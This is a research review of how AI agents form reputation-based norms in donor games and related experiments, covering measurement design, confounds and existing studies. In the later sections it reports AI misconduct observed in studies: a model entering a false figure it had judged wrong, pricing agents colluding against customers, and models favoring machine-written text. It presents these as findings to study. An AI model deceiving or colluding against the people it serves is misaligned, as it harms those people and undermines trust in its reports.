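| **List** | "Ben's last five choices, in random order: helped, helped, helped, refused, helped" |
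| **Count** | "Ben helped in four of his last five turns" |
| **Score** | "Ben's score over his last five turns is +3, with +1 for helping and −1 for refusing" |
| **Sentence** | "Five people have needed Ben's help recently, and he helped all but one of them" |

A donor can work out any of these from any other, so if donors help Ben more often with one format than with another, the presentation must cause the difference.

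The test would work as follows:

1. Use a one-shot donor game with fixed values of b and c. Omit the recipient's wealth, which can also reveal past conduct.
2. Write out all 2⁵ = 32 sequences of five choices, and present each in the four formats.
3. Write ten versions of each format, for example with "gave" instead of "helped" or with neutral letters for the two choices. That makes 32 × 4 × 10 = 1,280 prompts, far fewer than Pires and colleagues used.
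4. Calculate a reputation gradient for each version. The format matters if the gradients differ more between formats than between versions of the same format.
5. Repeat the test with the choice declared public and with it declared anonymous.

The lists can also be used to test whether donors respond to the order of the entries, even though the prompt describes that order as random. If they help Ben less when "refused" comes last, the order is affecting their decisions.

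Labels and chains need separate comparisons because they contain different information. To test a label, researchers could show every donor the full list and show half of the donors the word "good" or "bad" as well, along with the rule that produced it. The label then adds no information, so any effect comes from the word itself. To test a chain, they could give the same second-order facts either as linked records, in the style of Vallinder and Hughes, or as a short explanation such as "Ben refused Dan, who had refused everyone else".

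Researchers could find out whether agents in *SODE* relied on the score or the history by showing some agents only the score, some only the history, and some both. They could also pair a high score with a poor history in a few prompts to see which one the agent follows. Sommerfeld and colleagues similarly showed people comments that contradicted the record. The contradictory prompts should be rare and analyzed separately, because an agent that notices the contradiction may stop trusting either source.

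These single decisions would measure how a donor responds to someone else's record. In a population, the format also affects how donors expect their own records to be interpreted, as the results with one-bit signals showed. A second stage would therefore have populations play the game, each with one of the four formats. A program should write the descriptions from the actual choices, since agents that wrote their own might also differ in honesty or tone.

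## Inferring an agent's norm from its judgments and donations

A reputation gradient does not show which assessment norm an agent follows, because image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning differ only in how they rate people who have dealt with someone with a bad reputation.

A researcher can find an agent's norm directly by describing a donor in each kind of case and recording how often the agent calls the donor good, as Pires and colleagues did. Donations give only indirect evidence, because the agent first forms an opinion of the recipient and then applies an action rule, and the researcher sees only whether it helped. Several combinations of norm and action rule can produce the same donations. Milinski notes that the early experiments with people had this problem.

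High cooperation makes the problem worse. If 5% of players are bad, only about one recipient in twenty last dealt with a bad player, so a thousand donations include roughly 50 that can distinguish the norms. Researchers learn more if they write the recipients' histories themselves. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) similarly includes opponents with fixed strategies so that every model faces the same behavior.

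These histories must also make clear who is bad. Suppose Ben refused Dan, and Dan had refused everyone he met. Dan is bad under image scoring, but his reputation under simple standing depends on whom he refused. If the prompt states that Dan refused five people with good reputations, he is bad under all four norms.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an agent plays 80 one-shot donor games, 20 with each of four kinds of recipient. It intends to help recipients it considers good and refuse the rest, but does the opposite 10% of the time, so it should help about 18 of 20 recipients it considers good and 2 of 20 it considers bad. The table shows how each norm labels each kind of recipient, how many times the agent should help under that norm, and how many times it did.

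| Recipient's last act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning | Agent helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helped a good person** | good, 18 | good, 18 | good, 18 | good, 18 | 18 |
| **Refused a good person** | bad, 2 | bad, 2 | bad, 2 | bad, 2 | 3 |
| **Helped a bad person** | good, 18 | good, 18 | bad, 2 | bad, 2 | 17 |
| **Refused a bad person** | bad, 2 | good, 18 | good, 18 | bad, 2 | 14 |

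The first two rows cannot separate the norms. To compare the norms on the other two, multiply 0.9 for each choice that fits the norm and 0.1 for each that does not. Simple standing and image scoring differ only in the last row, where 14 choices fit simple standing and 6 fit image scoring. The ratio of their likelihoods is

(0.9¹⁴ × 0.1⁶) / (0.1¹⁴ × 0.9⁶) = 9⁸,

or about 43 million to one in favor of simple standing. The third row favors simple standing over stern judging by 9¹⁴, about 23 trillion to one.

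Simple standing is the best of the four candidates by these ratios, but it may still describe the agent poorly. An agent that followed it with a 10% error rate would have only about a 1% chance of helping 14 or fewer times in the last row.

A mixture of simple standing and image scoring fits the data better. If the agent applies simple standing with probability w and image scoring otherwise, it helps someone who refused a bad person with probability 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), which equals the observed 70% when w is 75%. The data are about 22 times as likely under this mixture as under simple standing alone. Calling the agent's norm "simple standing" would leave out that it holds a justified refusal against people about a quarter of the time. "Stochastic" describes the norm better than any of the four labels. Glynatsi and colleagues use that term for a norm that assigns a good reputation with some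 probability between 0 and 1.

Part of the mixture's advantage comes from fitting w to the data. A Bayesian calculation corrects for this by averaging over all possible values of w. If every value is equally likely beforehand, the mixture's advantage shrinks to about 7 to 1. The same calculation gives a 95% probability that w is between 47% and 94%, so 20 trials are enough to show that the agent often excuses refusals, but too few to estimate the rate precisely.

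The agent might also be careless. Fourteen of its 80 choices conflict with simple standing, an error rate of 17.5%. With that error rate, simple standing fits about 8 times better than it does with 10%, and the mixture then fits less than 3 times better than simple standing. More trials would help separate these explanations, because a careless agent should make errors equally often in every row.

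Even a well-supported mixture can have different causes. The agent's decisions may vary at random, or it may excuse refusals in some stories and never in others. Researchers can tell which by running each story several times. If the agent helps about 70% of the time in every story, its decisions vary at random, but if it nearly always helps in some stories and nearly always refuses in others, its decisions depend on the story.

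### Estimating strategies from many agents' choices

Economists use a similar calculation to estimate how common different strategies are in a group. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applies it to people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, under the name Strategy Frequency Estimation Method. The researchers list candidate strategies and calculate the likelihood Lᵢ(k) of each player i's choices under each strategy k. They then look for the shares φₖ that make everybody's choices together most likely, by maximizing

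Σᵢ ln [ Σₖ φₖ Lᵢ(k) ].

This is a finite mixture model, which assumes that each player follows one of a limited set of strategies. Among people playing with an AI partner, an estimated 55.6% used "grim" (cooperate until the partner defects once, then never again) when the two could communicate only before the game. That share was 43.2 percentage points lower when they could communicate repeatedly, and 40.1% of people then cooperated unconditionally. Grim and unconditional cooperation lead to the same choices with a partner who never defects, so they can be told apart only in games where the partner defects, just as the norms can be told apart only using recipients who dealt with a bad person.

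The result also depends on which candidates are considered. *Playing Against the Machine* includes only the most common strategies, because with short histories a long list risks overfitting and leaves some strategies impossible to tell apart. A donor-game study that considered all 4,096 pairings of a third-order norm with an action rule would have this problem with 80 donations per agent.

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) applies the method to language models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It scores each game from 0 to 1 on its similarity to each classic strategy, then averages the scores over games. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so they measure how closely a model's play resembles each strategy, not what share of agents follows it.

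Bayesian estimation is also useful for analyzing judgments. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, each participant rated 16 donors. The statistical model gave each participant a separate baseline, so someone who rates everybody highly doesn't count as evidence for a lenient norm. Bayesian estimation gives a range of plausible values for each effect, so it can support the conclusion that an effect is close to zero.

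### Other explanations for the same donations

**Guarding one's own image.** An agent that wants others to think well of it may donate according to the norm it expects them to apply. If it expects image scoring, it has a reason to help everyone, including recipients it considers bad. If it expects stern judging, it has a reason to refuse bad recipients even if its own opinion of them is lenient. Researchers can remove this motive by making the game one-shot and the choice anonymous, and can measure it by adding a public condition, as *SODE* does. In the invented example, a general wish to look helpful can't explain the 17 gifts to people who had helped a bad person, because the agent gave to only 3 of those who had refused a good one.

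An agent may have **fixed generosity**, meaning that it helps often or rarely regardless of who the recipient is. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that cooperation varies between providers and generations of models. An agent's overall rate of helping is weak evidence of its norm, though, and can lead to a wrong label. Suppose an agent ignores reputation and helps 18 of 20 recipients in every row. If the four norms are the only candidates, simple standing fits these donations best by far, because it approves of the most histories. An agent that refuses 18 of 20 in every row would appear to follow shunning.

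The remedy is to add "always help" and "always refuse" to the candidates and compare how the same agent treats different recipients. The cost of helping also has to be high enough that the agent sometimes refuses and low enough that it sometimes helps. In Leng and Yuan's test, GPT-4 nearly always gave at the lowest prices and rarely at the highest, so its choices at those prices would reveal little about its norm.

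A model may choose "cooperate" because the word sounds good. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) avoid this by calling the two choices blue and yellow and leaving the game unnamed. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the story around a game also affects how models play. When the payoffs were the same, models tended to cooperate most in a story about sharing between friends.

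Even neutral labels can bias a model's choice, so researchers should also vary which label stands for which choice. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reshuffled the lettered options each time a model answered. The word "bad" is also loaded, and researchers can replace it with a record of the recipient's acts. But a norm measured with neutral wording may not carry over to ordinary situations, so prompts with ordinary wording are worth testing too.

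**Unused second-order information.** An agent that ignores whom the recipient refused to help looks like an image scorer. It may have missed the information, misunderstood it, or considered it irrelevant, and only the last is evidence about its norm.

Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, recorded what 152 participants looked at before deciding whether to help a recipient. Participants could open up to four of ten items, five showing what the recipient had done and five showing how cooperative the people the recipient had dealt with had been. The other person's record affected participants' decisions when they first saw that the recipient had refused to help, but had no detectable effect when they first saw that the recipient had helped. Participants who first learned that the recipient had dealt with uncooperative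 people often didn't check what the recipient had done, and those who did check showed no sign of using it. This resembles staying (L7), one of the leading eight, under which a good donor keeps a good reputation after dealing with a bad recipient, whether or not they help.

A language model usually receives all the information in its prompt, so researchers can't see what it has taken into account. They could let it request records one at a time and log the requests. They could also ask it, in a separate conversation, whom the recipient refused and what that person had done. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, participants had to answer such questions correctly before rating each donor. But the questions may draw attention to second-order information, so it is safer to keep them separate from the decision.

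Treating repeated samples as independent when they are not overstates the evidence. The ratio of 43 million to one in the invented example assumes that the 20 decisions in the last row are independent. If the researchers had instead run ten prompts twice each and got identical replies both times, the agent would have helped in seven cases and refused in three, and the ratio would fall to 9⁴, or 6,561 to one. The same caution applies to the 50 runs per case at temperature 0 in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*.

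A higher temperature doesn't guarantee varied answers. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, collected 840 ratings of a person's statement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at temperature 1.0, and every one had the lowest possible fairness score. Reusing a random seed can also correlate answers to different prompts. Reblitz-Richardson found that some samples in *Principled Under Pressure* reused the same seed across scenarios, and accounting for this widened the affected confidence intervals by 10% to 48%.

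Researchers can reduce these problems by writing many different stories, using a new seed for each, and treating the story as the unit of analysis. In a population of agents, each donation influences later ones, so the unit should be the whole run. Judgments can also influence one another, so Yamamoto and colleagues randomized the order of the two cases with a bad recipient in their 2020 study, and in the 2025 study each participant judged only one scenario. A language model can judge every scenario if each is presented in a new conversation.

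### When judgments and actions disagree

Even after removing these confounds, researchers can't treat the two measures as interchangeable, because agents may not always act on their opinions. In *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, people's judgments conflicted with their intended donations. Participants rated donors lower for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one. Yet their odds of saying they would donate to these donors were about three times as high when the donor had refused a good recipient. A researcher who looked only at the intended donations would conclude that participants preferred unjustified refusals to justified ones.

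The paper suggests that Japanese participants may dislike people who are too generous, since the "good" recipients had donated in all of their last five turns. That might explain why participants forgave someone for refusing such a recipient, but not why they were also more willing to donate to someone who had helped one. The donations were hypothetical, so the result needs repeating with real money.

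Vitali and Banaji found that the link between judgment and giving depends on the model. They described a Person X who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both rated Person X poorly. In a related test, the models could give Person X up to $0.30. Claude typically gave nothing, but gave $0.15 when Person X had said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave $0.14 in the first case and $0.15 in the second.

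GPT-4o's gifts are therefore almost no evidence of its opinion. It may have divided the money about equally, which would be fixed generosity. Person X had not refused anyone help, and the money was imaginary, so the experiment does not identify either model's assessment norm. It does show that a model can condemn someone and still treat them the same as anyone else.

Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of a model's judgments with its choices is the most carefully controlled, although it concerns moral choices under pressure instead of reputation. In one of the 248 scenarios, a hospital administrator named Dana can report the true average waiting time of 38 minutes, or enter 29 minutes and earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including her own. The model judged what Dana should do in one conversation, and in another it was told that it was Dana and had to choose. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently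 judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when told it was Dana, it entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts.

In 19% of the scenarios selected for analysis, OLMo-3 usually took the action it had judged wrong. The analysis included only scenarios in which the model was at least sometimes tempted, so the rate over all scenarios would be lower. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure, the figure was still 10%. Part of this remaining gap between judgment and action is probably due to the format, because the models had reasoned before judging but had to act by replying with a single letter. Pressure raised the rate by about 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0 to 19. A more precise measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to each option, also showed a small effect of pressure, and its confidence interval excluded zero.

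Without a baseline for how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice, random variation can look like inconsistency. Reblitz-Richardson cites an earlier test by Strakhov and Claude (2025), in which nine models reversed 47.6% of their choices between judging and acting. That test used a single answer in each mode at temperature 1.0 and did not measure this baseline.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also acted against its judgments, but Reblitz-Richardson detected no such gap in Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. A norm inferred from a model's judgments therefore may not predict its donations, even if it does in a closely related model.

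Asking OLMo-3 and Llama to reason about the stakes before acting brought their choices closer to their judgments. Reasoning about an unrelated topic at similar length had less effect. A donor-game study should therefore allow the same amount of reasoning for judgments and donations, or the difference between them may come from the prompt. Vallinder and Hughes asked their agents to reason briefly before each donation, so those donations may match the agents' judgments more closely than donations chosen with a one-letter reply would.

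## Do the results show that agents form norms?

An agent can judge donors by a consistent rule without belonging to a group that has a norm. Twelve copies of one model might all excuse justified refusals because they had the same training, and they would judge the same way even if they had never met. To call the rule a group norm, researchers must show that the members maintain it. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests for this that require no assumptions about what happens inside the agents.

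### Three tests for a norm

The tests build on a definition from research on animals, in which a norm is a pattern of behavior that a community maintains through its members' reactions to one another:

1. Behavior converges, so that the members differ less from one another than they did before.
2. The pattern disappears when members can no longer affect anything that matters to the others.
3. Repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns.

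Animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the same water source, but this fails the second test because each would drink there whatever the others did. High-speed trading firms do affect one another, because the fastest firm takes the profit, but their race for speed fails the third test because every market of that design ends in the same race. Driving on the left passes all three tests, since other drivers enforce it and some countries settled on the right.

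A pattern that survives the second test can still count as a norm if the same community maintained it earlier, as when people have internalized a rule. But language models may have picked up a habit from text about people, in which case people once maintained it but the agents never did. Anagnou and Salge call this an "emulated regularity". In the experiment they give as an example, models gave up correct answers after reading that several other participants had all given the same wrong one. Those participants were lines in a prompt and could not react to the model. The characters in Pires and colleagues' stories could not react either, so the verdicts of the 21 models do not show a norm among agents.

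### Who supplied the goal?

Even when agents interact, experimenters usually give them a goal, such as accumulating units. Anagnou and Salge object that the outcomes then follow largely from the payoffs. In their view, such experiments show that models can sustain norms, but not which norms they would form from concerns of their own. Outside experiments, an agent may have aims to which nobody has assigned points. For example, a purchasing agent might be told to "get a good deal" while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent.

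Experimenters can reply that laboratory games with people also fix the payoffs. Wedekind and Milinski's students played for Swiss francs, and their choices still showed something about how people treat helpers. Anagnou and Salge accept the comparison but point out that researchers know much about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what models care about.

The reply works better for some questions than for others. A goal of earning points doesn't by itself explain why a population comes to share one assessment norm rather than another, because universal refusal, simple standing and stern judging can all be stable with the same payoffs. But the reply doesn't help predict what agents will do when their instructions are vague.

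To test whether agents form norms, Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing instructions that leave the goal open with matched instructions that state a payoff. To find out where a concern comes from, researchers could also compare a model before and after the training that makes it an assistant. They should measure what agents do instead of what they say, because an agent may apologize when others punish it and then behave as it did before.

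### The tests applied to donor games and gossip

Anagnou and Salge discuss the donor game but do not apply all three tests to it. The following assessment of the donor-game and gossip studies is my own.

| Study | Does behavior converge? | Does it disappear when agents can't respond to conduct? | Do runs end differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vallinder and Hughes** | Not measured, though average giving changed | Partly tested, with a shorter history | Yes, with Claude |
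| **Zhu and colleagues** | Some populations agreed from the start | Yes, in most models | Probably, with two models |
| **Ren, Fu and colleagues** | Partly, with some agents left isolated | Yes | Unclear from averages |
| **Cross and colleagues** | Unclear from averages | Yes, for agents told to be selfish | Unclear from averages |
| **Hu and colleagues** | Unclear from averages | Mostly, but the test also removed history | Unclear from averages |

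Vallinder and Hughes came closest to the second test when they showed donors only a recipient's last gift instead of its last three. Giving then rose less among Claude agents, but donors could still punish a recipient for that gift. A full test would let giving rise for ten generations and then hide all information about recipients.

Three of their five Claude runs ended with generous giving and two ended without it. This difference is weaker evidence of norms than it looks, because the two failed populations may have had no norm at all. Agents can refuse to help even when no one's reactions enforce refusal. Two generous populations with different rules, one excusing justified refusals and the other condemning them, would be much stronger evidence.

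Without gossip, helping fell to zero in six of the eight models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that it depended on gossip. Yet it is doubtful that these agents formed the norm together. With gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner helped in every encounter, including the first, when the message log was still empty and its copies had nothing yet to converge on. They all read the same prompt, which said that future agents might take messages into account, and the prospect of gossip was enough for each of them to start helping and to continue.

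Zhu and colleagues also provide some evidence for the third test, since some populations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 probably ended up helping and others refusing. Their one-digit signals, which had no meaning agreed in advance, could provide a cleaner test, since 1 might come to mean praise in one population and blame in another.

Hu and colleagues concluded that their agents had not internalized a norm, because the public game had little influence on a later anonymous round. Under the second test, we would expect the same result if the group had been actively maintaining a norm.

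Population size complicates the third test. In the naming game, agents meet in random pairs and earn points for choosing the same name, and populations tend to settle on one name. Anagnou and Salge judge that this passes all three tests, but weakly, because models favor some names. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction can amplify such preferences, create new ones or override them, depending on group size. According to Anagnou and Salge, every population above a certain size that reaches agreement settles on the same name. That threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the names. The donor-game and gossip studies used populations of 9 to 24 agents, so larger populations of Claude agents might all have ended the same way.

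### Punishing the punishers

Some experiments let agents discuss conduct or make rules, which gives them more room to create norms. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) looked for metanorms, political scientist Robert Axelrod's term for norms about enforcing norms. One example is that people who fail to punish cheats deserve punishment themselves.

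Seven GPT-4 agents each chose between taking a test honestly, for about 50 points, and cheating, for about 30 more. They then discussed the scores, which revealed who had cheated. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Cheating therefore lowers an agent's score on average if it is punished more than once for every three times it cheats. The prompt also gave each agent levels of boldness and vengefulness.

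Outcomes varied across ten repetitions with the boldest and most vengeful agents. In one, everyone punished one another, and in two, nobody punished at all. In two where almost everyone cheated, agents punished those who had punished cheating, because they judged that the punishers had disrupted order. In two more, a cheater retaliated against an honest agent who had punished another cheater.

Horiguchi and colleagues present this as the emergence of metanorms, including the punishment of those who do not punish cheating. But in the cases they describe, agents punish those who do enforce the rule. That is still a reaction to enforcement, and it shows that social pressure can protect cheating as well as honesty, but not that the agents solved the second-order free-rider problem that undermines image scoring.

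The researchers also let successful personality descriptions spread over 40 generations. In one of five trials, a high proportion of agents cheated, while in two others cheats quickly disappeared. These different outcomes fit the third test, although the trials also began with different randomly generated personalities. Running the trials without the option to punish would show whether punishment prevented cheating in the honest populations.

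### Voting on a rule for a shared lake

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the objection about goals. Its agents fish from a shared lake. They aren't given a payoff table, so they have to learn from experience how fishing affects the stock. In each round, they choose how hard to fish and may give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They also see how successful others have been, propose a rule in ordinary language and vote on the proposals. Everyone then receives the winning rule.

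The agents still get some of their values from the design of the experiment. Each agent starts with a principle such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", and agents that run out of wealth starve. A run ends when the fish run out, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

When fish stocks regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 populations survived nearly to the 50-round limit, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o populations typically lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek's agents adjusted their fishing targets as they learned, but GPT-4o's hardly changed theirs. When stocks regrew slowly, most differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance.

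Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system for three of the models:

| What agents could use | Average survival, in rounds |
|---|---|
| **Voting only** | 27.1 |
| **Voting and learning from others' success** | about 23 |
| **Learning from others' success only** | 17.6 |
| **Neither** | 16.2 |

I calculated the second figure, assuming that the paper's overall average of 21.0 covers all four versions. Voting on a shared rule evidently helped, while copying successful agents added little and may have done harm. Agents that start out selfish can copy whoever has just caught the most fish, which soon empties the lake.

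This is good evidence that a shared rule can coordinate agents, but it doesn't complete the second test. The researchers switched off punishment only in a simulation of simple rule-following agents, where cooperation then declined faster. The language-model agents could punish in every version. They also agree at the end of a run partly because the program announces the winning rule to everyone.

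The third test looks less favorable. The content of the final norms depended much more on the model than on whether the agents began altruistic or selfish, and models from the same company tended to produce similar levels of agreement. Training may have narrowed the range of norms that populations of these models could reach.

### Are models repeating what they have read?

Language models train on papers about games, so agents might reproduce published results instead of developing a norm. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, make this argument about the naming game. They showed 14 models the game's instructions and asked what the set-up resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge. When a population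 agrees on a name, its behavior therefore doesn't show whether the agents developed a convention or reproduced one from their training data.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that a model's ability to recognize the game does not explain the population's behavior. When asked, every model they tested answered that it was playing against one partner. If agents stuck to their first successful name, as the models recommended, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree. Small groups of agents that always used another name could also overturn an established convention, which would not happen if the agents were following a memorized script.

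Memorization is harder to rule out in the donor game than in the naming game. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the naming game because nothing in the literature determines which name should win, and they accept that memorized results may spoil games with a well-known outcome. The literature on indirect reciprocity does contain such an outcome, that people help those who have helped others. Vallinder and Hughes point out that a game may be over-represented in one model's training data and under-represented in another's, which could contribute to the differences they found between models.

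Hiding the name of the game does not settle whether agents form norms. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* is one of several papers to raise the concern that famous games appear thousands of times in training text. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports that models played disguised versions of simple games such as tic-tac-toe about as well as the originals, and often identified the original from its rules. The paper presents this as evidence that the models reason about each position. Because the models often recognized the games, calling donors "players" and gifts "transfers" would probably not conceal a donor game either.

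A stronger method is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with 12 open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but here it paid the responder 40 points, so the responder should reject any offer below 40.

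Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one model trained for reasoning, switched at the right point. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but lost points by accepting 33 and 37. Its threshold was close to a third of the total, the level below which people are usually said to reject offers. In another altered game, where cooperating always paid more, Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were playing the standard prisoner's dilemma.

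These results support the training-data explanation for some models, but asking a model whether it recognizes a game was a poor test, because recognition predicted none of the behavior that Bin Tareaf measured. Some behavior also depended on details unrelated to memory or norms. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

In the naming game, five models agreed on a name from the first interaction, always the first on the list. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, they still settled on the same name but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. The agents did have to negotiate, but a shared preference largely determined which name they chose. Copies of one model in a donor game may also agree because they started with the same preferences.

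Reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment helped less when the prompt made future payoffs less valuable, so they were not just repeating that helpers deserve help. But they may also have learned this response from training data, since the importance of future payoffs is a textbook result. A test like Bin Tareaf's could change the donor game so that every "gift" harms its recipient. Agents that repeat the familiar rule would still reward givers, while agents that consider the consequences would reward those who had withheld the gift.

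### Matching the group without matching its members

A population of AI agents may cooperate as much as people do but follow different rules. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people in a large prisoner's dilemma experiment. The players were connected in a network, and in each round every player chose one action to take towards all their neighbors. The prompts called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognize.

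Cooperation levels differed widely between models. Llama 4 came closest to the human data, with an early decline followed by a stable level, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. On a regular grid, people cooperated 37% of the time on average and Llama agents 29%. But the standard deviation between individuals was 17 percentage points for people and only 7 for the agents. After an agent had defected, the relationship between its next choice and the share of its neighbors who had cooperated was also the reverse of that in the human data.

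This is evidence against the idea that Llama was replaying the human experiment in detail, although it could still have learned the general course of cooperation from its training text. The averages also match partly because the best of nine models was chosen. For donor games, this implies that a human-like rate of helping is weak evidence about the assessment norm behind it.

### Agents with reputations outside the laboratory

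Some deployed agents already have public reputation scores, such as karma on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between an account's karma and its number of followers, and interprets karma as a sign of trust. But following an account takes almost no effort, and a widely seen account could gain both karma and followers without anyone rewarding its conduct.

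Other studies suggest that relationships on the forum are weak. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes engagement as fast but shallow, with many duplicated or formulaic posts. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found fewer mutual connections than in comparable random networks. Karma is also extremely concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.935 according to *Form Without Function* (2026). The coefficient is 0 if every account has the same amount and approaches 1 if one account has everything.

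Marketplaces are closer to the donor game, because an agent that trusts the wrong partner can lose money. ERC-8004, a proposed standard, provides public blockchain registries where agents can register an identity and receive feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined these registries on three blockchains to see whether the feedback is a sound basis for trust.

Feedback in the agent registry seems unreliable so far. *AgentValve* (2026) cites findings by Xiong and colleagues that more than 98% of feedback records contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. On each blockchain, a single top rating could lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold, which cost about five cents on Ethereum. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), many registrations are placeholders rather than working agents. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) adds that the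 registry identifies an account, not the economic actor behind it, so an operator with a bad record could presumably open a new account.

Nobody appears to have measured whether agents in these settings are more likely to help those with better records of helping others. Researchers could adapt Van Apeldoorn and Schram's field experiment with people. They would register agents that differ only in these records, have each send the same request for a costly service, and compare how often other agents agree.

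### Cooperation against people

In donor games, more helping counts as better because everyone affected is a player. But when sellers in a market cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. Vallinder and Hughes give this as an example of undesirable cooperation, and leave open how to build agents that cooperate when it benefits society but refuse to collude.

Pricing algorithms have learned to collude in simulations. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which reinforcement learners repeatedly set prices. The learners kept prices above the competitive level and used temporary price wars to punish any learner that cut its price. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on a variety of prices. This behavior resembles a norm more clearly than most of the donor-game results do, because the pattern is stable, sanctions support it, and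 the outcome varies between runs.

Those sellers met the same rivals repeatedly, so direct reciprocity was enough to sustain collusion. Reputation could extend collusion to sellers that rarely meet. If agents considered price-cutting a betrayal of other sellers, they would use gossip to warn a price-cutter's future partners and would consider it justified to refuse to deal with that agent. Zhu and colleagues also warn that gossip systems could unfairly exclude individuals or spread defamation.

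Agents may favor one another without being told to. Anagnou and Salge cite an experiment in which language models chose between human-written and machine-written versions of product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. The models preferred the machine-written versions more often than human raters did, although nobody had given them a reason to. A donor game could test for such favoritism by giving recipients identical records and labeling some as people and others as AI agents. It could also test for collusion by adding a bystander who loses more from each act of help than the recipient gains, and recording whether agents still praise the donor.
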